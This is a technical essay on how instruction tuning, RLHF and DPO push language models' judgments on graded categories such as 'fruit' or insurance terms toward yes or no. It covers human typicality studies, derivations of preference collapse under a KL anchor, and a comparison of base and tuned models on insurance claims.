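# How instruction tuning and RLHF change graded category judgments in language models

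## Graded categories and how a model's judgment is read

A graded category is one whose name applies to some things more than to others. "Tall", "fruit" and "harmful" all have cases that nobody disputes and cases on which competent speakers of English disagree. Language models judge such cases when asked whether a tomato is a fruit or a message is unsafe. Most models that the public uses are first trained to predict text, then trained further to follow instructions and satisfy human raters. To find out whether this further training also makes them apply graded words in a more all-or-nothing way, we need to compare a model before and after it. The comparison requires an account of how people use graded words and a consistent way to turn a model's judgment into a number.

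### Typical members and disputed members

Graded membership is the degree to which an item falls under a term, while typicality is how representative the item is of its category. Most English speakers consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, but a penguin is still clearly a bird. Whether a tomato is a "fruit" is less clear, at least in the kitchen, so the tomato is a borderline case, an item to which the term neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply.

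In 1975 the psychologist Eleanor Rosch published a classic set of typicality ratings, for which 209 native speakers of English rated 565 items from ten categories on a scale from 1, the most typical, to 7 (described in Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021, *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*). They rated robins and canaries as more typical birds than penguins and emus, and chairs and sofas as more typical furniture than clocks and vases. Typicality also predicts behaviour. People are faster to confirm that a robin is a bird than that an atypical bird is one, and they more readily extend a new fact to all birds if they learn it about robins. Neither the ratings nor these behaviours show that penguins are birds to a lesser degree than robins are.

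In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked about category membership directly. Thirty students gave yes-or-no decisions on 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, and then judged the same pairs again in a second session. The students agreed that chairs are furniture and that cucumbers are not, but they disagreed about bookends, and many reversed their own earlier answer. The forum post *Concepts Don’t Work That Way* quotes a book on concepts that gives a reversal rate of 22% for intermediate items, against under 3% for the best examples and the clear nonmembers. If the students had simply been careless, the reversals would have been spread more evenly across the items.

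Many items in these lists were borderline. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed 482 of them and found that 324, about two thirds, had been accepted as category members by between 5% and 95% of people. That proportion depends on which items the original researchers chose. The textbook chapter *5.2 Nature of Categories* describes another of Hampton's results, that people barely counted sinks as kitchen utensils and barely excluded sponges, with no obvious break between members and nonmembers.

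Typicality and acceptance correlated at 0.89 in the reanalysis, which raises the question of whether they are the same thing. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, argues that both depend on an item's similarity to a prototype, a mental summary of the category, but in different ways. Typicality keeps rising with similarity, while membership stays near zero, climbs through the borderline region and then levels off at one. Robins and penguins therefore both count fully as birds, even though robins are more typical. Other theorists, to whom Hampton responds in the paper, hold that typicality and membership need separate explanations. However, people accept tomatoes and olives as fruit more often than their typicality predicts, and whales and porpoises as fish less often. Hampton suggested that appearance matters more in typicality ratings and an item's underlying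 nature matters more in membership decisions. A typicality rating is therefore a useful but imperfect substitute for a membership judgment, in people and presumably in models too.

### Membership, agreement and confidence

Degree of membership, by convention, runs from 0 to 1. So do two other quantities that are easy to mistake for it. One is the application rate, the share of people who apply a term to an item when asked. In an example from Hampton, 60% of a sample say that chess is a sport. The application rate is then 0.6, but this doesn't mean that chess is a sport to degree 0.6. Everyone might hold a firm view, with 60% saying yes, or each person might be torn and say yes 60% of the time. Hampton thinks a mixture of the two is more likely, and the 1978 retest supports him, since the students contradicted themselves less often than they contradicted one another. In another study, Hampton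 let people answer "intermediate" for borderline items. Those who did were about equally likely to cite ignorance, ambiguity in the terms, or uncertainty over whether a broad or a narrow sense was meant.

Suppose a parent thinks it 90% likely that the children are at the chess club this afternoon and not at the tennis club. That 0.9 is confidence that a fact holds, and one phone call will move it to 0 or 1, but the call won't settle whether chess is a sport. *Human-Model Divergence in the Handling of Vagueness* (Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco and Van Durme, 2021) makes the same distinction. A sharper photograph or more context can clear up a poor input or an ambiguous question, but knowing the exact number of grains does not settle whether some sand is a heap.

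Degrees and probabilities also combine by different rules. Lotfi Zadeh introduced sets with degrees of membership in 1965, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* gives the simplest rules for reasoning with them, in which "not" takes 1 minus the value and "and" takes the smaller of two values. If chess is a sport to degree 0.5, then "chess is a sport and is not a sport" is also true to degree 0.5. But that sentence is a contradiction, so its probability is 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Fuzzy Logic* explain that, in general, the degree of a compound statement depends only on the degrees of its parts, while its probability depends on more than the probabilities of its parts.

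The epistemic theory of vagueness, which the philosopher Timothy Williamson defends, denies that membership comes in degrees. It holds that "tall" has a sharp boundary that nobody knows, and that apparent degrees are only confidence about where the boundary lies. *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller et al., 2025) builds its account of words like "recently" on this view. Hampton objects that nobody can explain how "tall" came to attach to one exact height. Research on language models can leave this dispute open, because researchers can measure the application rate whichever side is right. But if a model gives 0.6 to "yes", the number might reflect a borderline case, disagreement among the people who wrote its training text, or ignorance of the facts, and researchers can't tell which from the number alone.

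### From base model to aligned model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A model with only this training is a base model, and all later training is post-training. Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning, which is supervised training on example instructions and answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often follows. Raters compare answers, and developers fit a second model to the raters' preferences, then train the language model toward answers that this preference model scores highly. An aligned model has been through both instruction tuning and preference training.

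A model assigns a probability to each possible next token at every stage of training, so its judgments can be compared before and after tuning. The cleanest comparison is between a base model and the model tuned from it, using the same items and the same method of reading the answer. Even then the comparison is not quite equal, because an aligned model answers a question, whereas a base model may continue it with another question, as a quiz sheet would.

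### Four ways to read a judgment

The yes-probability is the probability a model gives to "yes" when someone asks whether the term applies, divided by its total for "yes" and "no":

yes-probability = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If a model assigns a probability of 0.54 to "yes", 0.36 to "no" and 0.10 to everything else, the yes-probability is 0.54 / 0.90, or 0.6. Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026), in *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, compute it this way at the first token of the answer, after instructing the model to reply with exactly one of the two words. This requires one pass through the model and no random sampling. But it leaves out the remaining 0.10, which may include answers starting with "partly" or "botanically". With a base model, it may leave out most of the probability.

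The probability a model gives to "yes" also reflects its answering habits. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) collected 1.1 million replies from eight released chat models, none of them base models, on up to 105 short moral stories in six languages. Each question was put in opposite wordings, "wrong?" and "right?". Every model leaned toward "no" in every language. The average lean was 0.11, meaning that the share of replies affirming a verdict was about 22 points lower when the question named that verdict than when it named the opposite one. With negative questions ("Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"), the opening word became close to useless when read by a fixed rule for what "yes" means. It conflicted with the rest of its sentence in 31.3% of replies, against 3.3% for plain questions. The study counted written replies, not token probabilities, but a habit that changes how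 often "yes" comes first must also change its probability.

A model's yes-probability also changes if the model writes out its reasoning first. Kraisingkorn and colleagues tested this on retail predictions, such as whether a shopper would redeem a coupon, across 13 combinations of model and task. In 12 of them, the immediate answer ranked shoppers more accurately than the answer after reasoning, by up to 14.5 points of AUC, a measure of how often a shopper who did act ranks above one who did not. Their starting checkpoint, which had no retail training, ranked shoppers better after reasoning on one task, by 2.2 points, and worse on two others, by 2.5 and 3.9. They call this checkpoint the base, but it already has a built-in format for written reasoning, so it is probably not strictly a base model. Redeeming a coupon is also a yes-or-no fact rather than a graded judgment, but the warning still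 applies that a yes-probability before reasoning and one after it are different measurements.

Many commercial models do not expose token probabilities, so the obvious substitute is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) reads token probabilities on a five-point scale where it can and takes ten samples elsewhere. Ten samples of a yes-or-no answer can only give estimates in multiples of 0.1, and if the true probability is 0.5, the standard error is about 0.16. More samples reduce the noise, but they do not bring out variety that the model rarely expresses. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 requests to name one travel destination produced two distinct answers, whereas a single request for a whole distribution produced 35. Sampling measures what the model will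 answer, while a requested distribution is the model's written description of how answers might spread, and either could be closer to what people do.

Researchers can ask a model for a numerical rating, say from 0 to 100. This works with any model that follows instructions, and it openly allows middle answers. When Kraisingkorn and colleagues asked for a likelihood before any verdict, the Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better) fell from 0.47 to 0.15, though only for outcome rates that had occurred in training. Other findings conflict. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists one study in which stated confidence is better calibrated than sampled probabilities, one in which token probabilities do better on less common questions, and one in which agreement among sampled answers beats stated confidence. These studies concern confidence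 in facts. A rating of 70 for "tomato" under "fruit" is also ambiguous, because it could express confidence, typicality or degree of membership.

*Don't Ask* (2026) takes a rating without sampling by multiplying each digit from 0 to 9 by its probability and adding up the results. This removes sampling noise but hides the shape of the distribution. A model that puts half its probability on 0 and half on 9 gets 4.5, the same as a model that splits it evenly between 4 and 5, though only the second model favors ratings near the middle of the scale.

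The probability of a whole sentence can be measured without asking the model a question, which makes it attractive for base models. One compares how probable "A robin is a bird" is with how probable "A penguin is a bird" is. However, the result depends on much besides the category. Longer text is less probable, and *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) notes that the choice of correction for length matters. Misra and colleagues add that a model may give an item a higher score because its name is common, or because of the choice between "a" and "an". They also found a model that splits "ostrich" into "ostr" and "ich", where the second piece is almost certain after the first. They therefore score only the word "bird", given everything before it. Even then, "flightless" is a good continuation of "A penguin is a", so it can take probability from "bird" for reasons unrelated to how well penguins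 fit the category. Sentence probabilities also have no natural midpoint, so they can order items but cannot show where "yes" turns into "no".

The method used to read a model's judgment can by itself make the model look all-or-nothing. Huang and colleagues scored each story by the share of replies asserting a given verdict. When the models answered in free sentences, 81% of the scores were at one end of the scale or the other, compared with 49% when the same models chose between two lettered statements. The two sets of scores still correlated at 0.92. A study that used one method for a base model and another for an aligned model could therefore find a large effect of training where there was none.

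### Sharpening, shift and collapse

Let p be the base model's yes-probability for an item and p′ the aligned model's. A simple formula with two parameters describes much of what training could do to it:

p′ = σ(k·logit(p) + b)

Here logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) is the log-odds, and the logistic function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds back into a probability. The formula raises the odds to the power k and multiplies them by e^b.

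When k is above 1 and b is 0, the formula produces sharpening, in which yes-probabilities move toward 0 and 1 and the items keep their order. With k = 4, an item at 0.5 stays there because its odds are 1, and 1 to the fourth power is 1. An item at 0.6 has odds of 1.5, which become about 5.06, so p′ is about 0.84. At 0.8, the odds go from 4 to 256, and p′ is about 0.996. When k is 1 and b is not 0, the formula produces a shift, in which all yes-probabilities move in the same direction. No ordinary value of k produces collapse, in which items that used to receive different judgments receive the same one and their order is lost.

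| Base model | Sharpening (k = 4, b = 0) | Shift (k = 1, b = 2) | Collapse (invented case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.004 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 0.80 | 0.996 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Rescaling undoes sharpening, since subtracting b from the new log-odds and dividing by k turns 0.996 back into 0.8. This doesn't work for collapse, because a judgment of 0.98 in the last column could have started as 0.5, 0.6 or 0.8. The gradation might still exist elsewhere inside the model, but it is no longer in the answer. In practice, a coarse reading makes sharpening hard to tell from collapse. With k = 4, items at 0.8 and 0.9 end up at 0.996 and 0.9998. The token probabilities differ, but both round to 1.00, and ten samples would nearly always give ten yeses for either item. Sampling can even produce sharpening without any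 training. The temperature setting divides the log-odds before each draw, so sampling between "yes" and "no" at a temperature of 0.25 has the same effect as k = 4.

With a matched pair of models, one can fit the slope k directly from their two sets of yes-probabilities. Without a pair, one can fit a single model's yes-probabilities against the rates at which people apply the category, where k = 1 and b = 0 would mean that the model answers "yes" exactly as often as people do. A higher slope can be an improvement, since some sharpening would bring a base model whose answers are flatter than people's closer to them. There are reasons to expect training for reward to raise the slope.

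The share of answers in the middle range is easier to compute than the slope, but also easier to misread. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues treated images with average human ratings between 15 and 85 out of 100 as borderline. If we apply the same range to the table, all five items start inside it. Three remain there after sharpening and only two after the shift, even though the shift doesn't change the slope. A fall in the middle share therefore shows that the answers changed, but the slope is needed to distinguish sharpening from a shift.

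Correlation with people's application rates measures whether a model keeps the items in the order that people give them. A rank correlation is unaffected by sharpening and shift, but it can fall when judgments collapse. Clear cases inflate it because nearly any model will rate chairs above cucumbers as furniture. In Hampton's 1998 reanalysis, typicality predicted acceptance with a correlation of 0.927 over all the items, but 0.850 over the 324 borderline ones. On Huang and colleagues' stories, the same model's judgments in two languages correlated at 0.88 overall and at 0.70 on contested stories. When a study gives a separate figure for borderline items, that is the one to look at.

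Whichever of these measures is used, a model's judgments count as graded only when the middle values fall on items that people disagree about. A wide range of probabilities is not enough, because random numbers would also fill the range. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues ran something close to this test. They asked people to place pictures on a slider from "no" to "yes" for questions such as "Is it cloudy?", and the average ratings followed a smooth S-shaped curve. LXMERT, an older system for answering questions about images that was trained on yes-or-no labels, gave scores near 0 or 1. If it had only sharpened the human curve, its scores would have followed a steeper S. But S-shaped curves fitted its scores about as badly as they fitted random numbers, so LXMERT had also put the pictures in the wrong order. This result cannot show what post-training does, because LXMERT has no base and aligned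 versions to compare. Averaging can also produce false middle values. A model that answers "no" to everything will deny both that an act was wrong and that it was right, so averaging over the two wordings gives every story a score of exactly 0.5.

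## Why training for reward pushes answers toward yes or no

Suppose 60% of raters say that a tomato is a fruit, and a model can answer only "yes" or "no". The model's optimal probability of answering "yes" could be 0.6, 0.98 or 1, depending on the training objective and how developers record the raters' answers. This optimum is where training would settle if it ran to completion, and we can calculate it exactly for a single item.

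### Supervised training reproduces its labels

In supervised training, the loss on each example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label. If developers draw labels at random from the raters, 60% of the labels for "tomato" will be "yes". A model with yes-probability q then has an average loss of

loss(q) = −0.6·ln(q) − 0.4·ln(1 − q)

The loss reaches its minimum of 0.67 at q = 0.6, where 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q). At q = 0.99 it rises to 1.85, because each "no" label then adds a large loss. A loss that is lowest when the model reports the true proportion is called a proper scoring rule. A soft label of 0.6 gives the same formula and so the same minimum.

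If developers keep only the majority label, every label for "tomato" is "yes". The loss is then −ln(q), which keeps falling until q reaches 1, and the same would happen if only 51% of raters had said "yes". Taking the majority removes the disagreement before training begins. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) note in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the vast majority of preference datasets either use a single rater or release only aggregated judgments. Using a single rater loses less information than a majority vote, because about 60% of the labels across many similar items will still be "yes". A model can learn that proportion if it generalises across the items instead of memorising each one.

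Instruction tuning is supervised training, so it could leave the tomato at 0.6 or raise it to 1, depending on whether the example answers vary the way people's answers do.

### What RLHF does to a 60% item

RLHF places a reward model between the raters and the language model. This is usually a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score r and assumes that a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)). Equal scores mean an even split, and a gap of 1 means that about 73% of raters prefer the higher-scoring answer. Developers fit the scores with the same kind of logarithmic loss as in supervised training, so a well-fitted reward model preserves the raters' disagreement. For the tomato, where 60% of raters prefer "yes", the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" is logit(0.6) ≈ 0.405.

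Reinforcement learning then looks for the answer probabilities π that maximise

average reward − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

The second term is the anchor. Here π_ref is the model that reinforcement learning started from, usually an instruction-tuned model and not the base model, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) over the trained model's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the known solution:

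π*(a) ∝ π_ref(a)·exp(r(a)/β)

Dividing the result for "yes" by the result for "no" and taking logarithms gives

logit(p′) = logit(p_ref) + logit(h)/β

where p′ is the trained model's yes-probability, p_ref is the starting model's, and h is the share of raters who say "yes". If the starting model is evenly split, its term is zero, and training multiplies the raters' log-odds by 1/β. So 1/β acts as the slope k in the sharpening formula, with the raters' application rate in place of the base model's yes-probability.

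| Raters who say "yes" | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.1 | Optimum at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 51% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 55% | 0.55 | 0.88 | over 0.999999 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.98 | over 0.999999 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.999999 | over 0.999999 |

β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). Developers have a reason to set it that low. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) tested two 7-billion-parameter models and found that weakening the anchor generally improved scores on a chat benchmark, until it became too weak.

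Assuming an evenly split starting model is convenient but not especially realistic. If the starting model already matches the raters, at 0.6 for the tomato, their opinion enters the formula twice and the slope becomes 1 + 1/β. Even β = 1 would then move the tomato from 0.6 to 0.69. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) make the general point that β = 1 returns the raters' preferences only if the starting model is uniform over the possible answers.

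The result also depends on the starting model's yes-probability. With β = 0.1, a starting yes-probability of 0.2 for the tomato becomes 0.94, but one of 0.01 becomes only 0.37. Two items on which the raters split identically can therefore end up on opposite sides of 0.5. Training for reward keeps the items in the raters' order only if the starting model gives them all the same yes-probability or already has them in roughly that order.

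All of this assumes that people who consider a tomato a fruit also prefer the reply "yes", that the Bradley-Terry model describes their choices, and that the reward model fits them exactly. It also assumes that the language model is flexible enough to reach the optimum for each item separately and that training continues until it does.

### Direct preference optimisation has the same optimum

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does away with the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the raters' comparisons. It might seem safer for borderline items, because its loss looks like the supervised one. For the tomato, let m be β times the change in log-odds since the start of training:

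m = β·(logit(p′) − logit(p_ref))

The DPO loss is then

loss = −0.6·ln σ(m) − 0.4·ln σ(−m)

This is the supervised loss with σ(m) in place of q, so the minimum is at σ(m) = 0.6, or m = 0.405. Solving for p′ gives logit(p′) = logit(p_ref) + 0.405/β, the same as for RLHF. The loss is still a proper scoring rule, but it fits σ(m) to the raters instead of fitting the model's own yes-probability to them.

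Majority labels push answers further toward yes or no under both methods. If every recorded comparison favours "yes", the DPO loss keeps falling as m grows, so no finite value of m minimises it. The fitted reward gap in RLHF grows without bound for the same reason. A stronger anchor would slow the movement toward 1 but would not change the limit.

### Training with no anchor

Without the anchor, the objective for the tomato is simply the average reward:

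q·r(yes) + (1 − q)·r(no) = r(no) + 0.405·q

This is a straight line in q, so the best value is q = 1. If 51% of raters say "yes", the line is flatter, with a slope of 0.04, but it still peaks at 1. The best strategy is therefore to give the majority answer with certainty, however slight the majority. Xiao and colleagues call this "preference collapse". The order of items collapses too, because an item with 51% agreement and one with 99% agreement both end at 1. If raters are exactly tied, every value of q is equally good.

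Supervised training avoids this because its loss is curved. When most raters would say "yes" and some would say "no", the penalty on the "no" answers grows without limit as q, the model's probability of "yes", approaches 1. Average reward has no such penalty, so a model that always answers "yes" loses only a fixed amount of reward for each rater who would have said "no", and gains more in total from the others.

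### Slocum and colleagues on overweighting the majority

Slocum and colleagues derive the result for RLHF and DPO in terms of voting. If 80% of a population prefers one answer, a model at the optimum with β = 0.1 gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. They attribute the problem to the KL term, although removing it entirely would make the model always give the majority answer. The term encourages the model to spread its probability across answers and penalises answers that the starting model would rarely give. Both effects have the same weight, β, so developers who weaken the penalty to let the model improve also weaken the incentive for variety.

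Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, gives variety its own weight, α. The optimum for a yes-or-no item becomes

logit(p′) = (β/α)·logit(p_ref) + logit(h)/α

When α = 1 and the starting model favors neither answer, this gives the raters' 60% for any β. DPO is the special case where α = β.

The experiment closest to graded judgment started with an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, an open model. The researchers trained it further on a preference dataset, using either DPO or their own method, then read the probabilities it gave the letters A to D on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and TruthfulQA. DPO made the model less well calibrated, so its probabilities matched its actual accuracy less closely. Raising α relative to β during training reversed this and eventually made the model better calibrated than the starting model, with accuracy similar to DPO's. This matched before-and-after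 comparison covers only preference training, because the starting model had already been instruction-tuned. The test questions also have correct answers, so overconfidence on them is only indirect evidence about graded category judgments, such as those about tomatoes.

In the group's other tests, more variety sometimes made results worse. On hard problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, their method beat DPO by 10% when each model had 128 attempts. DPO did best on easy and medium problems. In chat, more variety eventually reduced quality, and the best settings lay between DPO and exact proportionality. Slocum and colleagues suggest that overweighting the majority somewhat may help when disagreement is noise. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one dataset they used, and much of this disagreement is thought to be random error.

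There is also an argument for sharpening answers deliberately. Rafailov and colleagues argue that a model should know about a misconception that half of people believe, but should not repeat it in half of its answers. This is persuasive for misconceptions but much less so for the tomato, where the 40% who say "no" haven't got a fact wrong and, judging by the 1978 retest, probably aren't just answering at random.

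### Collapse during training

An optimum describes where training ends, not how it gets there. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study the path. They consider a model that chooses among final answers and moves steadily in whichever direction raises average reward. For two answers i and j with probabilities p_i and p_j,

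d/dt ln(p_i/p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

where a_i, the advantage, is the reward for answer i minus the model's current average reward. Each advantage is multiplied by the probability of its own answer, so a frequent answer gets larger updates than a rare answer of equal quality. They argue that this feedback makes collapse onto a few answers inevitable.

For an item with only "yes" and "no", the right-hand side simplifies to 2p(1 − p)·Δr, where p is the yes-probability and Δr is the reward gap. For the tomato, whose gap is 0.405, p moves toward 1 from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, p changes only through sampling noise. The movement slows as p approaches 1, so the odds eventually grow roughly in proportion to training time, whereas the paper argues that they grow exponentially in the general case. Adding a third, worse answer makes the balance between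 two equally rewarded answers unstable, because both then have a positive advantage and the more frequent one pulls ahead.

In one experiment, researchers built a grid with two equally rewarded end points, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. They trained a model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares rewards within a group of sampled attempts, and added a bonus for variety. The model reached both end points early in training, but by the end nearly all its attempts went to the one with 35 paths. When the researchers divided each reward by how often its end point had occurred in the group, the model kept reaching both. Something similar could happen in language if one verdict can be phrased in more ways than another, but the researchers did not test this.

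The paper's language-model experiment trained Gemma-3 4B Instruct, an already tuned model, on three kinds of puzzle with many valid solutions, all of which earned the same reward. After GRPO, the model's samples covered 16%, 32% and 10% of the valid solutions, respectively, compared with 44%, 90% and 61% after training with the corrected rewards. These figures compare the two training methods but do not measure how much variety either removed from the original model.

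Sinha and colleagues say that their equation holds regardless of KL regularisation, as long as the objective is still expected return. But adding a KL anchor changes the objective. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the anchored objective has a single optimum, which gives some probability to every answer the starting model could produce. If the starting model favours neither answer and β = 0.1, the probability in the tomato example should stop at 0.98. The guarantee is weak in practice, because an answer's probability could be as low as one in a million. Both GRPO runs on the puzzles had an anchor, so their coverage might be low because training had not reached the optimum, or because the starting model already favoured a few solutions.

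### Why actual models may behave differently

The derivation predicts a tendency but does not show that any released model has it. Real training often stops far from the optimum. Chen and colleagues checked how often four publicly available preference-tuned models gave the raters' preferred reply a higher probability than the rejected one. The models did so for 40% to 54% of pairs, depending on the model and on whether the score corrected for length. Perfect training would have reached 73% to 99%, using the median over a range of β values. DPO rarely corrected pairs that the starting model had ranked wrongly. So if a starting model leans toward "no" on the tomato, actual training may leave it there even where the formula predicts "yes". Xiao and colleagues add that stopping early reduces the bias from the starting model, whichever answer it favours, but can't remove it, because the training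 target itself is biased.

Raters usually judge the whole reply, not just its verdict. If they care more about clarity and tone than about whether the reply calls a tomato a fruit, the verdict might move their preference only from 50% to 52%. The reward gap is then 0.08 instead of 0.405, and with an even start and β = 0.1, the yes-probability becomes 0.69 instead of 0.98. The gap could also be larger than 0.405 if raters heavily mark down replies that disagree with them. Only the ratio of reward to β affects the optimum, so we cannot work out the slope from a published value of β unless we also know the size of the reward gaps.

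The assumption that both replies start out about equally likely is also harder to justify for longer replies. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of replies from their starting models, one reply was usually far more probable than the other, perhaps because the replies differed in length. The assumption is safer for "yes" and "no" because both are single words.

Hedged answers are the most direct exception. Suppose the model can also reply "it depends", and 64% of raters prefer this to a plain "yes". The Bradley-Terry scores might then be 0 for "no", 0.405 for "yes" and 1 for "it depends". With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities for the three replies, the optimal policy answers "it depends" 99.7% of the time. Training has still made the model nearly certain of its reply, but that reply marks the case as borderline. The yes-probability, which compares only "yes" and "no", would be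 0.98, the same as for a model that never hedges.

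## Insurance terms: base and instruction-tuned models compared with human readers

Insurance claims are one of the few subjects on which researchers have put the same graded questions to base models, their tuned versions and people. An insurer and a customer might disagree, for example, over whether a GPS unit is an "accessory" covered by a car policy. American judges often decide such disputes by the word's ordinary meaning, which is how ordinary English speakers would understand it. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, where the question was whether "landscaping" included installing an in-ground trampoline, the federal judge Kevin Newsom asked language models what the word meant. He argued in a concurring opinion that models can usefully predict ordinary usage because they train on a huge variety of text.

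A base model has had only that training, so the argument should apply to it at least as well as to a chatbot. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 138 insurance claims. Twelve of the models form six pairs of a base model and its tuned version: four sizes of Meta's Llama 3, from 1 billion parameters (1B) to 70 billion (70B), plus OLMo-2-7B and gemma-7b. The Llama-70B pair is a looser match than the others, because the base model is version 3.1 and the tuned one is version 3.3. GPT-4, Ministral-8B-Instruct and GPT-2-medium are unpaired. The paper calls the tuned models instruction-tuned, but their developers say they also had preference training, so the pairs measure the effect of post-training as a whole.

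### One claim, as people and models saw it

The scenarios come from an earlier study of human readers by Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023), who wrote 138 scenarios based on 46 real-world policy scenarios. In one, Steve's car insurance covers damage to his car and to "car accessories" while they are in or on it. A minor accident damages the GPS unit in his car, and he files a claim. Other scenarios depend on the meaning of terms such as "leaking", "wear and tear" and "first responder".

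The participants, all native English speakers in the United States, said whether the policy covered the claim ("yes", "no" or "can't decide"). They also rated their confidence and estimated how many people in 100 would agree with them, but Purushothama and colleagues used only the first answer. They report 1,338 participants in one place and 1,346 in another. Each scenario received about 30 answers, so each person must have judged about three scenarios. The majority favoured coverage in 84 scenarios and opposed it in 54.

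The application rate here is the share of people who answered "covered". A "can't decide" answer therefore seems to lower the rate just as a "no" does, although it is the clearest sign of a borderline case. With 30 answers, a rate of 50% has a standard error of about 9 points, so even a model that output the true rates would not match these figures exactly.

The models read the same policy and scenario. The question then began "Considering just how 'accessory' would be understood by ordinary speakers of English" and asked whether the policyholder was covered, yes or no. The prompt ended with "Final answer is:", which encouraged the model to answer in its first token. The researchers added the probabilities of "yes", "Yes" and "YES" to get the probability of "covered", and did the same with "no" for "not covered". Most of the analysis used Δ, the probability of "covered" minus the probability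 of "not covered", which runs from −1 to 1. If a model gives 0.45 to "covered" and 0.30 to "not covered", Δ is 0.15.

People and models answered slightly different questions, because only the models' version singled out one term. This may explain the paper's most striking disagreement. Belinda's home insurance covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". She fills her bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Only 17% of people said that the policy covered this, but GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", with a Δ of 0.85. GPT-4 was asked how people understand "internal source", and a bathtub in the house plausibly is one. The people's question didn't single out that term, so they could also consider whether paint counts as water.

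### The range of probabilities before and after tuning

For the plainest phrasing of the question, the paper reports the lowest and highest probability that each model gave to an answer, and the number of "covered" verdicts. A verdict is the answer with the higher probability.

| Model pair | Range, base | Range, tuned | "Covered" verdicts of 138, base | "Covered" verdicts of 138, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
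| Llama-70B | 0.21–0.48 | 0.02–0.85 | 28 | 59 |
| Llama-8B | 0.14–0.37 | 0.11–0.74 | 80 | 0 |
| Llama-3B | 0.09–0.52 | 0.16–0.69 | 127 | 53 |
| Llama-1B | 0.06–0.29 | 0.15–0.59 | 138 | 138 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.19–0.56 | 0.00–0.99 | 70 | 53 |
| gemma-7b | 0.19–0.49 | 0.00–1.00 | 39 | 131 |

These ranges must pool the values for "covered" and "not covered", because the tuned Llama-8B reaches 0.74 without a single "covered" verdict and the tuned Llama-1B reaches 0.59 without a single "not covered" verdict. A model could therefore have a wide range without distinguishing between any two claims, for example by giving every scenario 0.11 for "covered" and 0.74 for "not covered".

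Purushothama and colleagues point out that the range is wider after tuning in all six pairs. Some of the widening could come from tuned models giving less probability to tokens other than "yes" and "no". The yes-probability excludes those tokens, and the pooled ranges limit the values it can take. If the base Llama-70B always gave "yes" and "no" a probability between 0.21 and 0.48 each, its yes-probability had to lie between 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.48), or 0.30, and 0.70. After tuning, the model gave one of the answers 0.85 on at least one scenario, leaving at most 0.15 for the other, so its yes-probability there must have been outside those limits.

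The same calculation shows that yes-probabilities spread further apart in OLMo-2-7B and gemma-7b, but only barely in Llama-8B. It is inconclusive for Llama-3B and Llama-1B, where a drop in the probability of other tokens could account for all the widening.

These limits also put every yes-probability from the base versions of Llama-70B, Llama-8B, OLMo-2-7B and gemma-7b between 0.25 and 0.75. All of these answers are borderline under the 15-to-85 rule that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues applied to human ratings. The paper's tables do not show how many answers stayed borderline after tuning, and such a count could be misleading. The tuned Llama-8B answered "not covered" every time, but its yes-probabilities must lie between 0.13 and 0.50, so nearly all of them could still count as borderline.

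### Why a narrow band is not fine gradation

Middling probabilities from a base model may mean that it treats coverage as a matter of degree, but they may also mean that it is barely answering the question. They therefore don't establish that tuning replaces graded judgments with definite ones.

The base Llama-8B never gave either answer a probability above 0.37, so at least 26% of its probability always went to other tokens. For the base Llama-1B, at least 42% did. If a base model gives "covered" and "not covered" probabilities of 0.30 and 0.35 on one claim, and 0.24 and 0.28 on another, the yes-probability ("covered" as a share of the two answers' total) is 0.46 both times. The model judged the two claims alike, and the probability of "covered" fell by 0.06 because the model was less likely to give either answer on the second claim.

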